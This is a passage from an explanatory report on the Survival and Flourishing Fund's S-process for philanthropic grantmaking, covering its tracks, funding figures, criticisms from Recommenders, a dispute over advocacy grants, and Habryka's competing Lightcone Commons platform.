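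Suppose 20 Speculators make one $50,000 grant each, and Tallinn sets B at the $1 million they have spent. Nineteen of the grants are sound. The twentieth has a one in ten chance of looking so good that the others seem almost worthless by comparison, and otherwise it does harm. If it looks that good, the Speculator who made it receives nearly the whole $1 million. The average return on that $50,000 grant is therefore close to $100,000, so a Speculator who cared only about budget would make it.

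This would only happen, though, if Recommenders entered figures that were very far apart, and Mowshowitz had found in 2021 that they kept theirs within a modest range. If the spectacular grant came out only twice as valuable per dollar as the rest, it would settle at about $95,000, for an average return of less than $10,000, which would make the bet a bad one. The commenter was right about the formula, but the way Recommenders fill in the numbers probably removes most of the incentive.

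Nobody replied to the comment. SFF's February 2025 description still has no provision for negative values, though it warns that a badly received grant can hurt the reputations of both the recipient and the Speculator.

### From fast grant to entry ticket

By 2024, applicants who received at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants were also guaranteed consideration in the main round. Recommenders could still look at the others, but didn't have to. Speculators had until two weeks after the deadline to decide.

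The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) suggests that many Speculators used their grants to get applications into the round. Of the 80 applications it lists, 21 had received exactly $10,000 in Speculation Grants. The Recommenders disagreed with some of the other Speculation Grants. A laboratory at the Australian National University had already received $480,000, but the amount judged right in the round was $32,000.

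The filter saved the Recommenders a lot of reading, and with about 40 Speculators to approach, an unusual project needed to convince only one. An applicant that no Speculator sponsored depended on a Recommender's special attention. Nine recipients in 2024 got through without a Speculation Grant. Eight of them, including a governance laboratory at Brown University and a Berkeley professor's research, received money from the Fairness Track, one of two new panels, and accounted for more than four fifths of the total it recommended. The Speculators had evidently not been looking for the kind of work this panel wanted to fund.

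### The Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks

In 2024 and 2025 SFF invited twelve Recommenders and divided them into three panels, with six on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. All three panels could fund any eligible applicant. The synthetic mean Recommender, which is the averaging Recommender that Habryka described to Chen, also had money to allocate. By 2025 SFF weighted the average to give each person equal influence, which matters because Recommenders' figures have no common unit.

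| Source of recommendation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic mean | $1.69 million | $3.58 million |

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts the development of AI, received $505,000 in 2024. The Freedom Track, a panel of three people, recommended $352,000 of this, or 70 per cent. The Main Track recommended $71,000 and the Fairness Track nothing, and the synthetic mean added $82,000. Without the Freedom Track, the group might still have received more than the remaining $153,000. Money from one Recommender lowers the value of the next dollar for all the others, so the Main Track might have given more if the Freedom Track had given less. The same three people could also have funded the project from seats on a single large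 panel, but on the separate track they had some money reserved for them and were asked to look for something in particular.

Mowshowitz describes serving on the Freedom Track in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), published under his first name, Zvi. SFF had worried that its usual process gave too little weight to freedom, especially regarding AI. When he asked how much the panel should emphasise it, he was told to give it some emphasis, but not to the exclusion of other things. Few applications made a strong case about freedom, so he read them all, moved the explicitly freedom-focused ones up his list and otherwise funded what seemed best. He could compare notes with only two other Recommenders, which made it hard to divide up the work.

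A year later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that Recommenders had "substantially" crossed the boundaries between the themed tracks. SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million from the Freedom Track, and its three members directed nearly as much as the six on the Main Track. Yet applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all sources. Nearly all of MIRI's $1,607,000 came through the Freedom Track. The Main Track, where Bourgon and Soares sat, recommended $46,000 for MIRI, roughly what one would expect if both had recused themselves. The AI Futures Project received $1,530,000 from the Main Track alone.

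The separate panels did little to spread the money across causes. About $29 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 went to work on AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

### What had changed by 2024

Three years after his first round, Mowshowitz found "an embarrassment of riches". There were more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. He credited part of the improvement to the Speculation Grant filter. Being better than nothing was no longer enough, and an applicant who didn't quickly strike him as outstanding had little chance of getting his money. In 2021 he had been content to wait for better opportunities, but now he expected advanced AI soon and wanted donors to spend much faster.

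Applicants seemed to have taken his old advice. Many asked for far more than they had ever spent and told a tidy story linking themselves to credible people. Mowshowitz went through his figures separately to reward modest requests, and at least one other Recommender marked down the ambitious ones.

New software helped by letting Recommenders build a curve from several straight pieces, so they could value an applicant's first $100,000 highly and anything beyond it at almost nothing. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 and the Recommender's best alternative is worth 4. With the old straight line, an applicant that could use $100,000 would get $60,000, and one that persuaded the Recommender it could use $500,000 would get $300,000. With the new curve, both can get exactly $100,000. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more still paid off slightly, but much less than before.

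He didn't think the shortage of time had improved at all. He had well over 100 applications to evaluate, and about $1 million depended on his decisions. He read most applications once and looked selectively at the attached documents. Even when he investigated applicants properly, he rarely spent more than an hour on the phone with them. He felt most confident when somebody he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive result himself. He knew this favoured insiders and tried to correct for it, but doubted he had corrected enough.

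## The disputes of 2026 and a rival platform

For 2026, SFF planned to organise $20 million to $40 million of giving. It intended $14 million to $28 million for a Main Round with the same three tracks as before, and the rest for three new theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. SFF hoped the theme rounds would reach projects that earlier rounds might have passed over. Each theme round would have its own Recommenders with relevant expertise, who could consider only the applications entered for their theme, a stricter separation than between the tracks. SFF expected results from the theme rounds by the end of November 2026, but its homepage so far announces only the Main Round's results.

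### Twice the expected money

The Main Round ended at $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range and nearly twice the total for 2025. SFF had also underestimated the first round of 2023, which came to $21 million against an estimate of $10 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. This time most of the excess came from a new Funder, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He has given away more than $1 billion through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation formerly known as Open Philanthropy.

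The grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for the round total $63.1 million, of which Moskovitz gave $29.0 million. Tallinn's share is $34.1 million, including $9.0 million in Matching Pledges, so he would have exceeded the estimate on his own.

The two donors spread their money differently. Tallinn supported all 115 entries on the list and Moskovitz supported 70. Tallinn gave $775,000 to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and pledged up to $1,426,000, while Moskovitz gave it nothing. ALLFED had relied on Tallinn in 2019, but in 2026 Moskovitz gave it $562,000, while Tallinn gave only $19,000 and pledged up to $92,000. Habryka's Lightcone received the most, $3.68 million, of which $3.01 million came from Moskovitz.

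### A Recommender's complaints

Before the Funders had decided on any of these grants, one of the six Main Track Recommenders published *SFF is very suboptimal*. A fellow Recommender who endorsed the post called its author Zach. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, replied to him in the comments.

Zach first complained that SFC had told Recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the compulsory parts alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4, which allows about 20 seconds per application. Ashkie answered that the round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and that the required workload was otherwise the same apart from the extra skimming. Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals.

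That explains the increase, but it doesn't show that 30 hours was ever realistic. Fifty evaluations in 30 hours would leave 36 minutes for each, even if recommenders spent no time on meetings or skimming. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, wrote that he had consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and that the process was breaking down under the number of applications. Recommenders also have a reason to work longer, since Funders tend to give more money to those who have done more work.

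The two sides disagreed more about the software. Zach reported that it regularly deleted his changes. Ashkie checked the edit log and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. Zach said that a bug had made it impossible to score all the applications. Ashkie replied that the bug affected three proposals and that SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. Zach also blamed AI for the applications' confusing short names, but SFC's staff had chosen those by hand. Ashkie conceded that the software did not consistently meet the standard SFC wanted.

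A more serious charge was that some Recommenders' value curves did not reflect their actual beliefs. One Recommender's curves fell to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant, so that person's money could not take any applicant past that amount. After Zach objected, the Recommender raised the limit for some applicants. The fellow Recommender who endorsed the post thought he might be the person described, and said the figures had made more sense in context. The limit could have mattered, because seven recipients ended up with more than $1.7 million, counting pledges.

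Zach expected worse errors with Matching Pledges. SFC had explained the details only at the very end, and he thought several Recommenders had left the settings at their defaults. Ashkie's reply did not address this concern. Pledges made up about a seventh of the money in the final list, so the concern deserves an answer more than the complaints about names and text formatting.

Applicants had to complete what Zach considered an exceptionally long form by 22 April and then wait until September for a decision. Ashkie pointed out that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in fast grants in April and May. He also defended the form's length, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications, which would compete with the careful ones for attention. One commenter, used to US National Institutes of Health applications of over 100 pages, found SFF's much easier. Chen, who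 had applied for his own organisation and helped others to apply, told Habryka that SFF's was the most complicated application process he had ever seen.

Despite these criticisms, Zach thought the funding decisions were moderately good. He guessed they produced more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget, and he considered SFF "substantially net-positive", leaving aside any better funds it might have crowded out. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms but remained positive about the process overall.

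### A standing foundation or a new panel each year

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, apparently by the same Recommender, examines whether the method itself is at fault. It discusses a foundation as the alternative, where a donor gives money and broad instructions but leaves most decisions to permanent staff. The author did not know which approach was better and blamed most of SFF's problems on poor execution.

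One advantage of a foundation is that its staff can promise a charity money on condition that it does something, or tell it what to expect next year. They can also discuss and fund sensitive work in private. A Recommender learns only at the end how much money there is to direct, and may not be on the next panel. This follows from letting the donor decide last, so better software wouldn't change it. A donor could commit a budget to each Recommender in advance, but would then lose much of the control that makes the S-process attractive.

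The same problem makes it hard to start projects that nobody has proposed. A commenter who looks for people to fund in reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction, said each such grant takes days or months of work. Much of that work can go to waste if no donor has said beforehand how much they would pay. Speculation Grants help a little, since Speculators know their budgets, but another commenter thought the sums were too small for much biological research.

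Tallinn has partly got around this by giving outside the S-process, for instance through the Initiative Committee. SFC is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which leading AI companies would help check each other's security. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it. A funder can use a prize to request a particular result, which is hard to do through a panel that ranks applications.

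The author's claim that SFF had no institutional memory is less clear-cut. A commenter pointed out that three to six of the six to twelve Recommenders usually return, SFC has permanent staff, and the 30 to 40 Speculators stay on between rounds. Habryka thought an S-process could be much better at retaining knowledge than Coefficient Giving, though he admitted this was "pretty unproven". But SFF doesn't assign anyone to follow a particular charity from year to year, so returning Recommenders will remember some applicants well and others hardly at all.

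Habryka's main argument for the S-process was that it protects donors from being misled. He said that foundation staff share a reputation and so have reason to present a united front to the donor, which he called a "mutual reputation protection alliance". Recommenders, by contrast, have different worldviews and criticise one another's evaluations. The author was unconvinced, because Recommenders competing for a donor's money also have a strong reason to say what that donor wants to hear.

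Both incentives are probably real, and which matters more depends on how much criticism takes place. If only one Recommender has studied an applicant, as was usual in 2021, the others can't say much about that Recommender's judgement. A round with 200 applications and overworked Recommenders is likely to have many such cases. Habryka's argument is therefore strongest for large or controversial grants, which several people have reason to examine.

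Both systems allow donors to coordinate with one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives other donors the Recommenders' suggestions for spending beyond Tallinn's budget. A panel finds it harder to take account of a foundation's plans. Zach complained that his colleagues paid too little attention to whether Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, would fund a project anyway. If it would, an SFF grant may simply save Good Ventures money.

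### The dispute over advocacy groups

Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked all Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations after about 25 of them had more or less heard that they would get the money, and that this decision in particular had pushed him to build a competitor. He guessed that the block held up $5 million to $6 million, but gave a range of $3 million to $10 million. One of the grants was for $500,000.

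He also described a recent rule that permanently excluded anyone who did something remotely like advocating violence, including telling a joke in which a fictional character does so. He feared such rules would make people afraid to speak and give their opponents something to use against them. Chen warned that AI had edited the transcript these details come from, sometimes distorting its meaning.

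Habryka said that a small board ran SFF and had "a lot of opinions". He named Critch, Ashkie and an Eric, whose surname appears garbled in the transcript but who is probably Eric Rogstad, a Recommender in 2019. Critch therefore still had a say in how the fund worked seven years after setting it up, although he now runs a healthcare company, HealthcareAgents. He is also the volunteer president of BERI, which received $549,000 in general support in the 2026 Main Round. Habryka did not say whether or how Critch and the other two had voted on advocacy.

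SFF's side of the story is mostly missing. Neither its 2026 application page nor its general FAQ, updated in March, contains a rule against advocacy groups. The climate round explicitly welcomed policy advocacy, and the animal welfare round explicitly welcomed legislative advocacy. Zach gives Habryka's account some support, since he mentioned confusing new policies meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. Ashkie corrected several of Zach's other statements but not that one. The Recommender who endorsed Zach's post had a further concern, which he did not name. SFF had asked him not to write about it until the fund settled a final policy in September.

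PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, still received $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz in the Main Round. SFF's policy on campaign groups may have restricted only the fast grants, or SFF may have relaxed it before September.

Even a temporary block could do harm, because a charity that is running out of money may not last until the autumn. It may also miss the round, since more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, and SFF says that Recommenders rarely add applications without one. The S-process gives Funders the final say over the applications that reach them, but the organisers can influence which ones do.

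### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched his alternative in July 2026. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, describes a platform open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Funders can choose projects themselves or rely on evaluators, the platform's name for what SFF calls Recommenders.

He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The largest named backers of SFF's competitor were SFF's own two Funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders put in as much, and Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. With the smaller contributors, the offers from everyone but Tallinn came to about $14 million, enough to meet his condition.

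Funders split costs in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one is giving $3 million and another $1 million. The first wants a project to get $100,000, and the second wants it to get $150,000. They share the first $100,000, paying $75,000 and $25,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, and Lightcone charges another 3 per cent, with discounts for large donors. Without discounts, a $20 million round in which evaluators direct all the money would earn them $400,000 and Lightcone $600,000. The evaluators' fee pays for work that takes at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. It also gives them a reason to favour granting money now, because an evaluator earns $60,000 for directing $3 million but nothing for persuading the same funder to wait for better projects.

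Many of the other rules respond directly to complaints about SFF.

| | SFF in 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One Main Round a year, plus theme rounds | A round every three months |
| Deadline to decision | About five months | About two months |
| Individuals | Only with a charity as sponsor | Can apply directly |
| Entry to a round | Speculation Grant, or a Recommender adds the application | No fast grant needed |
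| Reading | Skim everything, form opinions on at least 50 | Evaluators choose |
| Meetings | Required | Optional |
| Matching Pledges | Part of the calculation | Ordinary evidence about a project |
| Special themes | Two extra tracks and three theme rounds | None |

Habryka at first described some of SFF's rules as stricter than they were. A commenter involved in running SFF's rounds pointed out that Recommenders could add applications that had no Speculation Grant and only had to skim most of the others. Habryka changed his wording on both points. He also removed a claim that evaluations had to follow a fixed rubric, which turned out to be an optional checklist for improving notes.

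On the new platform, neither funders nor evaluators can veto a grant that somebody else wants to make. SFF's Recommenders had already given up their veto in 2021, so the more important difference is that Habryka promises not to restrict what evaluators may recommend. Lightcone can refuse to handle a payment through its own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly.

Fast grants also work more simply than under SFF's impact futures. If someone with a fast-grant budget gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the budget. Funders can add more for grants that turned out especially well.

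The application has only four required sections, which raises the problem Ashkie warned about. Lightcone's staff therefore give each application several ratings from one to five stars, along with a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. A commenter asked whether the staff's preferences would steer the money. The ratings don't exclude anyone, but busy evaluators may well start with the applications with the most stars.

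Habryka would also have considerable influence. He selects the evaluators, except those funders bring, and is one himself. If funders keep changing their allocations in response to one another, he can propose a compromise or remove a funder from the round. This is somewhat awkward for a platform whose founder complained about the opinions of SFF's board, though a dissatisfied funder can leave before the final commitment.

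He also has a financial interest in drawing donors away from SFF, since Lightcone earns a fee on what they give through its platform. But Lightcone received more than anyone else in SFF's latest round, so he has been criticising a fund that supports his own organisation. Zach and Chen independently made similar complaints about the application form, so his complaints about the form are easier to trust than his account of the blocked grants.

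Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round of grants and published a report on them. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds, perhaps in early 2027, and to cut the average wait to two or three weeks.
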